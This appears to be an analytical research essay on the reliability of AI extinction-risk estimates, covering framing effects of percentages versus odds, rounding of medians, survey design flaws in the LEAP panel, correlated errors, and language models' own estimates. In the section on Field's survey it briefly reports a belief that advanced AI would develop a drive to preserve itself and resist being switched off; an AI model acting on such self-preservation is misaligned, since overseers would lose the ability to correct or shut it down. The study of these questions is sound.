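The second answer is hard to defend as a forecast, so it may not reflect what people really believed. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.0043 percent, or about 1 in 23,000, for extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone, such as an asteroid. The graduates' new figure, which covered all causes, was more than 600 times lower.

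The median for AI, however, remained a similar proportion of the median for all causes, at 40 percent in the first survey and 50 percent in the second. People seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how AI compares with other dangers but almost no sense of the absolute numbers.

Many respondents may have chosen numbers to convey a general sense of the risk rather than a precise estimate. In a further survey, the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, and Karger reports that several people chose the lowest number still on it. He thinks they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. He also recounts that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself on a New York Times podcast as an optimist about AI and extinction. When the interviewer suggested that she saw no chance of extinction, she answered,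 in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

Even people who handle risks for a living use such labels loosely. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes interviews with cancer specialists, who preferred to call almost impossible events "improbable", especially when talking to patients.

### Two changes at once

The second survey differed from the first in both the answer format and the list of examples, so the drop could come from either. To tell them apart, the institute would need two more groups, one answering in percentages after seeing the examples and one answering in "1 in X" without them. The table fills the two missing cells with invented medians:

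| Format | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1 in 20 (measured) | 1 in 200,000 (invented) |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 1,000 (invented) | 1 in 15 million (measured) |

In this made-up case, the examples alone lower the median by a factor of 10,000 and the format alone by a factor of 50. Together they would lower it by a factor of 500,000, which would nearly account for the 750,000-fold drop in the real surveys. With other numbers in the empty cells, the format could explain almost all of the drop or almost none.

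One reader of the results thought that a list of very unlikely events would lower answers much more than the change of format would. The critic who suspected the tournament's experts of anchoring disagreed, and expected the effect of format to persist even with few examples, because people mostly see odds used for remote chances, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for things like elections, where the probability is usually between 5 and 95 percent. Someone who thinks extinction is "extremely unlikely but not impossible" will therefore pick a number that sounds extremely low in the format they are given. To the critic, 0.1 percent feels low and 1 in 1,000 feels high, though they are equal.

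The first reader proposed pairing each format with the kind of example that usually goes with the other. One group would see rare events as percentages (0.0003 percent for lightning, 0.00001 percent for a newborn becoming president). The other would see only common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. The first group should give lower estimates if the examples matter most, and the second group should if the format matters most. The survey that removed the lowest examples is a step towards this test. People who chose the lowest number on the list were clearly responding to the examples, but copying cannot fully explain the original result, because the median of 1 in 15 million is lower than the 1 in 10 million given for the newborn.

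A proper version would also assign people to groups at random. The graduates had already answered once, and someone who gets the same question again with a list of tiny probabilities may well conclude that their first answer was too high.

### Whether experts would move as much

The institute employee who commented on the experts' settled views said that the staff had spent little time on this framing effect when they designed the tournament, and that its size surprised them. The employee expected the effect to be smaller among the experts, and also thought that superforecasters should be better than the public at converting between percentages and odds.

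The critic agreed that the effect would probably be smaller than on the public, but pointed out that an effect much smaller than a factor of 750,000 could still be large. For example, switching to odds might lower the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold. The superforecasters' median for extinction through AI would then be 0.00038 percent, or about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 0.0003 percent, or about 1 in 330,000. Both effects would be far smaller than the one on the public, as the employee predicted, but the estimates would no longer alarm many people, and the experts would have become slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

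The institute had not tried the second format on either group when Karger gave his interview in 2024, and no such trial seems to have appeared since, so the existing evidence is indirect. In the employee's favour, both groups are willing to give very small percentages. The superforecasters' median for extinction through AI by 2030 was 0.0001 percent. The experts' medians rose from 0.02 percent for 2030 to 3 percent for 2100, a factor of 150, so they were not using every small percentage just to mean "unlikely". In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute again got a very low median from experts, 0.08 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow. All their answers could still be too high by some common factor.

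However, answer formats do affect AI researchers. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely high-level machine intelligence was within a given number of years, and others the mathematically equivalent question of how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Grace reports that in 2022 the first group's combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance after 46 years and the second group's after only 29, and that the same effect was very robust in 2016. This 17-year difference is tiny next to a factor of 750,000, but it shows that knowing a subject does not protect people from the effects of format. Skill at forecasting may not help much with unlikely risks either, since Karger says that most research on good forecasting uses questions whose true answers lie between 20 and 80 percent.

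If the critic is even partly right, the median is the figure most likely to be wrong. On the 2022 question about "extremely bad" outcomes, 52 percent of the researchers answered below 10 percent, about half of them with 0. If all of them meant something like 1 in a million, the median would fall from 5 percent to 1 in a million. The mean of 14 percent would fall by at most 2.7 points, because almost all of it comes from people who gave high answers. It would fall much further only if many of those people, like Khan, had used a number such as 15 percent to mean "low".

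### Better ways to ask about small probabilities

Researchers cannot check which format gives the more accurate p(doom), but they can check this for other rare events. Karger tried this with Rodriguez during the interview by asking for the chance that a person in the US dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure is around 1 in 50,000.

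Her first guess was at least 20 times too low, and her second was too low by a factor of only 1.4. Seeing an example of a rare event raised her estimate and made it more accurate, so such examples do not always lower people's answers. As Karger noted, one person's guesses do not establish a general pattern.

Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment in 2024. With a few hundred people's forecasts collected, some ways of asking were giving more accurate answers about rare events than others, but Karger did not know whether this would last. The institute had by then listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among five research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. A later paper, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), compares two ways of asking people to forecast continuous quantities,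 either by giving the probability of each range or by giving the value at a given probability. Its questions are closer to the AI Impacts questions about dates than to questions about the chance of extinction.

One reader of the institute's plans suggested asking people to choose an order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. They would not need to know anything about lightning, but the list of choices would itself be a scale, with a top, a bottom and a tempting middle. The same reader suggested showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1 percent to extinction through biological causes and 0.8 percent to natural pandemics would see that they had attributed 80 percent of the biological risk to nature, and could then correct either number. This would catch inconsistent answers, but not answers that were all 1,000 times too high.

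### Round numbers

People who guess in percentages also tend to choose round ones. Suppose everyone in a survey picks whichever of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 is nearest to their belief. If the median belief is 7.4 percent, the published median is 5. If the median belief rises to 7.6 percent, the published median doubles to 10. But if the median belief rose from 3.1 to 7.4 percent, the published median would stay at 5.

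This supports Grace's explanation for the odd pair of medians in 2022, that the middle of the distribution lay close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. Of the 162 people who answered the question about loss of control, 81 gave 10 percent or more. If one of those 81 had said 5 percent instead, most of the answers would have been below 10 percent, so the median for that question would also have been below 10 percent.

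In 2023, the share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more ranged from 41.2 to 51.4 percent, depending on the question's wording. The medians again made this moderate difference look larger, because each was either 5 or 10 percent. The share answering 10 percent or more would have been a better headline figure because it changes gradually as people change their minds.

Rounding also makes agreement between surveys less informative. A median stays at 5 percent as long as fewer than half of the answers are below 5 and fewer than half are above it. This is how the median could stay at 5 percent from 2022 to 2023 while the share of researchers who answered 10 percent or more fell. Two groups that share no evidence and haven't seen each other's figures can also match by chance. If each group's median is equally likely to be 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 percent, the two medians will match one time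 in five.

Ratios between rounded figures are less reliable than the figures themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected rapid AI progress to raise catastrophe risk fivefold, an estimate based partly on expert medians of 2 and 10 percent. If the experts at the median rounded to the nearest of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, the 2 could represent 1.5 to 3.5 percent and the 10 could represent 7.5 to 15 percent. The true ratio could then be anywhere from 2.1 to 10.

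### Three scenarios for 2030

In 2025 a dispute over the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel raised the same problem for questions with a fixed set of options. The panel's first survey, that summer, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28 percent chance and the rapid one 23 percent, which leaves 49 percent for the moderate scenario.

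Yarrow's forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress. Respondents could not choose stagnation, and calling the lowest option "slow" might have led them to see it as the least they should expect. An author of the institute's report replied that the question asked which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that other questions in the survey allowed for very little progress, that a longer list of scenarios would have tired respondents and made their answers worse, and that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already come true. The author agreed, however, that the report should have included the words "best matching" when it gave the results.

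Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute that year, argued that the answers showed little sign of a problem. If experts had found the slow scenario absurdly ambitious, he reasoned, more of them would have put their weight on it. Yarrow replied that 95 percent for "slow" could equally have been taken as proof that people had seen past the framing. Only a second version of the question could show whether the options mattered. Such effects can be large. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave full automation a 50 percent chance by 2047 when the question used the word "tasks", and by 2116 when it used "occupations".

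Yarrow is right about the method, since asking only one version of a question can't show whether that version biases the answers. The claim that the slow scenario was extreme now looks weaker. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that by May 2026 an Anthropic model could complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person about three hours. It could probably also complete half of the eight-hour jobs, more than four years earlier than in the slow scenario.

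Yarrow also found a plainer mistake. The survey had not asked for the probability of each scenario. It had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030, and the institute had reported the answers as probabilities. If p is a panel member's probability of rapid progress, the share they should expect to choose "rapid" is:

expected share = p × (share if progress is rapid) + (1 − p) × (share if it is not)

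Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 percent. If they gave rapid progress only a 1 percent chance, the expected share would be 10.8 percent, so the question greatly exaggerates small probabilities. Someone who predicted the most likely result instead would answer 10 percent in both cases.

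Probably few people worked this out in the middle of a long survey. One forecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question as asking how likely a scenario was to win the most votes. He largely withdrew his earlier advice to Yarrow to take the results seriously.

The institute asked about the panel because votes can be counted, whereas a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored if people still disagree in 2030 about whether it happened. It also maintained that the report's main findings did not depend on this question, one of 18. By early December 2025 it had corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. In the new wording, the average expert expects 23 percent of panel members to say that the rapid scenario fits best.

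The panel's survey of April and May 2026 used a better format for a similar question. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer is a probability, but it can still be scored by counting votes. Had the question about rapid progress used this format, the person in the example would have answered 20 percent, matching their own belief, because 90 percent of the panel is a majority and 10 percent is not.

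The next survey reused the slow and rapid scenarios, this time as assumptions for the catastrophe estimates. Anyone who has to give a number for each scenario can guess that the two numbers should differ, which may have widened the gap between them. The institute could check this by randomly assigning half the panel to each scenario.

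## Whether the estimates agree, and what agreement would show

Anchoring, deference and rounding can all make estimates more alike, but there is agreement to explain only if the estimates are similar. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome in AI Impacts' surveys was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but individual answers varied widely each time.

### Stable medians and scattered answers

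Estimates from well-known people span almost the whole possible range. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists guesses from 0 percent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent to almost 100 percent (Roman Yampolskiy and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). Even people who work on AI safety or have worked at the leading companies give very different numbers. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects three from autumn 2026: more than 10 percent within a decade from Hubinger, about 50 percent with no stated period from Geoffrey Irving, and a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

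These two estimates differ more than they appear to because they cover different periods. At a constant yearly risk, Hubinger's 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year, while Williams' 70 percent over three years is about 33 percent a year. Williams' yearly figure is therefore about 30 times Hubinger's, although the original figures differ by a factor of seven. However, Hubinger gave only a lower limit, and Williams assumed that nobody would intervene.

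AI researchers are just as divided. In 2022, a quarter of them gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, and 48 percent gave it at least a 10 percent chance. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers to the 2023 question about extinction or severe disempowerment through AI advances ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

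A median can stay the same while opinions change considerably. Grace found that the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 percent chance rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. According to AI Impacts, another team asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in a 2019 survey and got a median of 2 percent, which also makes the run of identical medians look less impressive.

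People who give the same figure may still have very different expectations. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48 percent of those researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Researchers may also not realise how much they disagree. Of 671 respondents asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, only 10 percent said "a lot".

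The 2022 forecasting tournament produced the widest range. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate for extinction through AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that AI experts' short-term estimates ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Such ratios exaggerate the disagreement. A forecaster who says 1 in a billion and one who says 1 in 1,000 differ by a factor of a million, but by only 0.1 percentage points, and both confidently expect humanity to survive. People who say 5 and 50 percent differ by only a factor of ten, but would probably want very different policies. Half of the superforecasters gave answers between 0 and 0.38 percent, so in percentage points they largely agreed. Almost all of the AI experts' estimates for 2100 lay between 1 in 1,000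 and near certainty, so they were closer together as ratios but much further apart in percentage points.

### The 2021 survey of safety researchers

People who study AI risk for a living might be expected to agree more. In May 2021 an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff tend to be very worried about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university institutes, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less" than it might have been, each for a different reason:

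| Reason in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | About 30% |
| AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | 30% | About 40% |

Answers to the second question ranged from 2 percent or lower to at least 96 percent.

Even in a field this small, people had a poor idea of what their colleagues believed, and the results surprised them in both directions. In 2017 the survey's author had predicted that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would assign a probability above 10 percent to a claim much like the first question. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58 percent) did. Another member of the community had forecast a median of 10 percent for that question, half the actual figure.

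A commenter who had been collecting published estimates in a database compared the survey's estimate with about 15 of them and found that it ranked roughly fourth highest. This is partly because the survey asked about a future drastically worse than it could have been, which can include one that is pleasant for everyone in it. One respondent said they had split the difference between that reading and the destruction of the world.

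A second survey that year covered a broader set of causes but got lower answers, so the definition can't be the whole explanation. Its 75 respondents, from an overlapping group of organisations, estimated the chance of any existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse. Their median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 23 percent. They chose from a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

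The first survey also had more respondents from MIRI, who made up 5 of the 27 who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the second. The median answer to the question about AI systems' behaviour was 70 percent among MIRI's staff and 26 percent among the others who named an employer, so MIRI accounts for only a little of the difference between the two surveys. The first survey's author suspected that some respondents were anchored by a forum discussion that led to the survey, or gave high answers because they knew the author's own view, but nobody has tested either suspicion.

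### Whether people give lower figures in public

That forum discussion had raised the suspicion that worried people lower their figures in public to avoid seeming strange, much as the tournament participant at 22 percent suspected. Worried people might also publish no figure at all. Either would make named estimates lower than anonymous ones.

One researcher similarly admitted to noticing that they gave unusually low probabilities for advanced AI arriving within ten years when talking with people who might find high numbers off-putting. They had also felt uneasy about answering 65 percent in a survey they believed was anonymous, when they expected respected colleagues to answer 10 percent.

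The first 2021 survey fits this explanation, because its anonymous answers were higher than most of the named estimates in the database, but other anonymous surveys do not. The survey at the 2008 Oxford conference and AI Impacts' 2016 survey both had medians of 5 percent, and the median of the second 2021 survey matched Ord's published estimate of one in ten. The pressure may affect some people, but it has not produced a consistent gap between anonymous and named estimates.

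Any such pressure has probably weakened since. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Irving and Williams have both given much higher figures under their own names. A direct test would be to ask everyone the same question and tell a random half that their answers would appear under their names.

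### Explanations for similar figures

Some resemblances remain, such as the repeated medians of 5 percent and the cluster of prominent estimates near 10. Several explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Estimates change when beliefs about AI progress change | Experts on the 2026 panel gave higher estimates for rapid progress | The 5% median did not move in 2023, when researchers began to expect powerful AI much sooner |
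| Shared community | Members resemble each other and differ from outsiders | Tournament experts had more community ties than superforecasters, and higher estimates | MIRI's staff were far from other safety researchers in 2021 |
| Deference | People move towards those they trust, and can say whom they followed | Hinton, and the biology expert in the tournament | Tournament participants hardly moved towards each other |
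| Anchoring | People who see different figures give different answers | The AI experts' median was near the figures in their background material | Superforecasters had the same material and gave 0.38% |
| Rounding | Answers pile up at 5, 10 and 20% | The medians of the AI Impacts extinction questions were all 5 or 10% | It does not explain why people choose 5 rather than 1 |
| Who chooses to answer | People drawn by an interest in AI risk give higher estimates | The Harvard audience and the 2026 summit | AI researchers who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5% |
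| Selective quotation | Quoted figures are more alike than unquoted ones | The 2019 median of 2% is much less famous than the 5% | It cannot make separate surveys return the same median |

The change in researchers' timelines is the most direct evidence on the first explanation. According to Grace and colleagues, researchers in the 2022 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060, and in the 2023 survey that date moved up to 2047. It had moved by only one year in the six years before that. AI Impacts' oldest question assumes that such machines will exist, so an earlier date need not change the answer. Even so, having less time to prepare should have worried some researchers, yet the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell.

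Estimates can also agree because people reason in the same way, even if they share no evidence. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has an enormous eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be overconfident to go very low, and says 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high. If many people reason like this, they will say 5 percent for many unfamiliar disasters, whether or not they have seen anyone else's figure.

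The tournament contains a hint of this. Its AI experts gave a median probability of extinction through AI of 1.1 percent by 2050 and 3 percent by 2100. Its nuclear experts' medians for extinction through nuclear war by the same years were 1.2 and 3 percent. Evidence about AI cannot explain this similarity, but it could come from a shared sense of how high the probability of a serious threat to humanity should sound. With only 14 nuclear experts, it could also be a coincidence.

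A community can develop its own sense of what sounds reasonable. In another of titotal's examples, a prominent thinker's guess of 5 percent for a new danger spreads through anchoring and deference until it seems the moderate position. If the first guess had been 0.1 percent, that might have become the moderate position instead. The example is hypothetical, and it is hard to test because nobody can rerun a community's history with a different first guess.

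In the tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and concern about AI is common in it. But the 42 percent covers experts on every subject, not just AI, and people may go to such meetups because they are already worried about AI. Comparing the estimates of experts who had attended with those of experts who had not would be more informative.

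How much could the choice to answer have distorted the AI Impacts surveys? In 2022, 17 percent of the researchers contacted took part. Suppose that those who gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10 percent were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Among all the researchers contacted, their true share would then be:

(48 / 2) / (48 / 2 + 52) ≈ 32 percent

If researchers who saw some risk were 1.5 times as likely to reply as those who saw none, correcting for this would raise the share who answered 0 from 25 to 33 percent, and the median would still be between 0 and 10 percent. The median would fall to 0 only if they were three times as likely to reply. That much self-selection seems unlikely because the invitation described the topic vaguely, but a weaker effect could easily turn a true median of 2 or 3 percent into 5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*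 (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could push the figures either way, because people who expect AI to become very powerful may find that reassuring or frightening.

A writer can quote estimates selectively without being dishonest. If published estimates can only be 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 percent, at least three of any eleven must match. A writer who looks for agreement will therefore find it, and a reader who sees only the three matching figures can't know about the other eight.

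### Beliefs about AI or membership of a group

If estimates depend on people's beliefs about how AI works, people who share those beliefs should agree on the risk, whatever their job. Job should be a better predictor than those beliefs if estimates mostly follow the views of a person's professional group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some evidence, although its survey measured agreement with statements rather than probabilities.

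The 111 respondents, mostly academics, fell into two broad camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

Answers also differed by job. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered, and Field recruited most of this group through a single fellowship programme.

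There are too few safety researchers to account for both camps. The difference between them and everyone else would by itself create a correlation of only about 0.1 between thinking the risks are overstated and thinking AI is easy to switch off. Field counts two beliefs as linked only if their correlation is at least 0.25. The beliefs must therefore also go together among academics and people in industry, which favours the first explanation. This support isn't very strong, because "the risks are overstated" and "we can always turn it off" are nearly the same opinion.

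Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that humans could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But familiarity with another central concept, instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation), had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Some respondents may also have learned the terms because they were already worried.

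Field's survey included a small experiment that could have separated these possibilities. Each respondent read one of four texts chosen at random. Some were warnings about advanced AI, and one was an ordinary news article that didn't mention it. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Respondents read for under five minutes, which is a weak test of whether knowing the literature would change their minds.

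Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts in the tournament but not extreme short-range ones. Believers and sceptics mostly expected similar things in the next few years, which suggests that the beliefs dividing them are about the distant future. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, divides arguments from debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals, and traces the different conclusions to different premises. However, people can also choose premises to suit a conclusion they already hold or one that their colleagues expect, and a transcript would look much the same either way.

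### How much correlated estimates are worth

How much evidence similar estimates provide depends on whether their errors are independent. When they are, high guesses tend to cancel low ones, so the average becomes more accurate as more people answer. Errors that people share don't cancel, and they stay in the average no matter how many people answer.

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity and their errors are typically the same size. Let σ² be the variance of each person's error (the average of its square) and r the average correlation between two people's errors. Then:

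variance of the average's error = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For m independent estimates it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally accurate:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| r | 40 estimates count as | 1,321 estimates count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,321 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 93 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The effective number of independent answers cannot exceed 1/r however many people respond, where r is the correlation between their answers. At a correlation of 0.3, a survey of 1,321 researchers provides hardly more information about the risk than a survey of 40.

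Nobody has measured r for p(doom), and nobody can measure it directly, because that would require comparing the estimates with the true probability. The wide spread of estimates does not show that r is low, because a shared error shifts all the estimates together without changing the spread.

A high correlation between estimates would not prove that people copied each other. If ten doctors read the same blurred X-ray without conferring, they may all miss the same fracture. Averaging their opinions evens out each doctor's own mistakes, but not the errors caused by the blur. If one doctor had read the X-ray and the other nine had repeated that doctor's conclusion, the average would also keep the first doctor's own mistakes.

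Estimates made with the same method can also share the same errors. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages, assumed a 50 percent chance of surviving each, and multiplied. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore how much success at one stage raised the chances at the next. Anyone who used the method with their own percentages could easily have made the same mistake, and so could people who imitate Carlsmith's six steps.

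None of this makes a large survey pointless. It depends on whether the survey is supposed to show what researchers believe or how great the danger is. The answers to the 2023 question had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 percentage points. As an estimate of the average opinion among such researchers, the mean therefore has a standard error of 23/√1,321, or about 0.6 points, if those who replied were typical. As an estimate of the risk itself, it would have a standard error of about 15 points if r were 0.3:

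23 × √(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 15

Grace and colleagues warn of a similar confusion about the forecasts in their survey of when powerful AI will arrive. The uncertainty band around the average forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because their predictions had converged.

### The agreement of 241 language models

The closest agreement on any of these questions is among AI systems. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first of AI Impacts' extinction questions. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers'. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes some of the variation. Based on the study's reliability figures, single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 5.8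 points, still a quarter of the researchers'.

Kauk does not regard the answers as independent judgments. The models' training text probably includes the published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. But the models' figure of 10 percent does not simply repeat the survey's result, because the researchers' median for the same question was 5 percent. It is closer to Ord's figure for AI and to the survey's median for loss of control, which the models gave as the most likely cause of such a disaster in 88 percent of their answers. Nobody has traced where the models' figure came from.

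Some of the variation between models is harder to attribute to copying. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 percent among the cheapest models to 13.2 percent among the most expensive, which are usually more capable. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher. Kauk suggests that models may be starting to understand their own abilities, or that newer ones may share more of their training data, and proposes testing this by training models without the published estimates. Until someone does, the 241 answers could amount to very few independent estimates. If their errors had a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, they would count as only 1.2.

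## Whether such figures should be followed or published

A person who knows little about AI and hears that researchers put the risk at 5 percent has a respectable argument for moving towards that number:

1. AI researchers know things about the risk that the listener does not.
2. Their estimates reflect that knowledge.
3. They all make mistakes, but the mistakes partly cancel when someone combines their answers.
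4. The published figure is therefore better informed than the listener's own guess, and the listener should move towards it.

Most people reason this way about weather forecasts and medical advice. How far to move one's own estimate depends on how well the argument's premises hold for an event that has never happened.

### Whether the estimates reflect knowledge

AI researchers know more than most people about how fast the technology is improving and how it goes wrong. But the chance of extinction also depends on how governments, companies and armies would respond to a dangerous system, and building AI teaches researchers little about that. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, found that the reasons participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as a scenario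 in which an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

A forecaster could defend a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for p(doom). Car insurers can use past cases because they have records of thousands of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory works for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how much dust would ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of how technology and governments will develop.

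Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster's track record cannot reveal a habit of overestimating rare risks, which they call "simply empirically undetectable". Forecasting contests often use a logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. If an event does not happen, someone who gave it 1 percent scores −0.01, and someone who gave it one in a million scores almost exactly 0, a tiny difference for estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is just as good but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent and the two answer different questions, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better one would score higher.

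This is too strong, because most of the 100 million questions are needed only to average out the luck of answering different ones. If both forecasters answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events below 1 percent, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned such an event, about 1,000 would be enough. Researchers need fewer still when they know the true rate, as with Karger's question about bee stings. However, such a test would not show that skill with bee stings carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with a forecaster who has an excellent record on elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a record on ordinary questions does not justify much trust on a very different one.

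### Whether the errors cancel

Errors cancel only if they are largely independent, and nobody can measure how independent they are in p(doom) estimates. If people share a bias, a larger group can even do worse than a small one, as Beard, Rowe and Fox point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020).

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the shared bias is upward. Many people go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. They also argue that logarithmic scoring encourages high answers, because a forecaster who gives 0 probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. The scoring rule explains less of the bias than they suggest, because someone torn equally between 0.01 and 10 percent gets the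 best expected score by reporting the average, about 5 percent, which is their actual probability once they account for their uncertainty.

They mention that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave these out because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That principle doesn't help a reader who wants to know how large the risk is, though it may be a good one for governments. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about selection effects in both directions. Three superforecasters declined to join the tournament because they thought the risks were too small to be worth their time, while the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks.

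Despite these problems, the argument for deference still holds in a weaker form. A published figure is some evidence, especially for a listener who had never considered the question, but it is a poor basis for choosing between, say, 2 and 10 percent.

### What 38 answered questions show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute could compare the groups' accuracy. Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks. Each percentage below is the probability that the group gave to the result that occurred:

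| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

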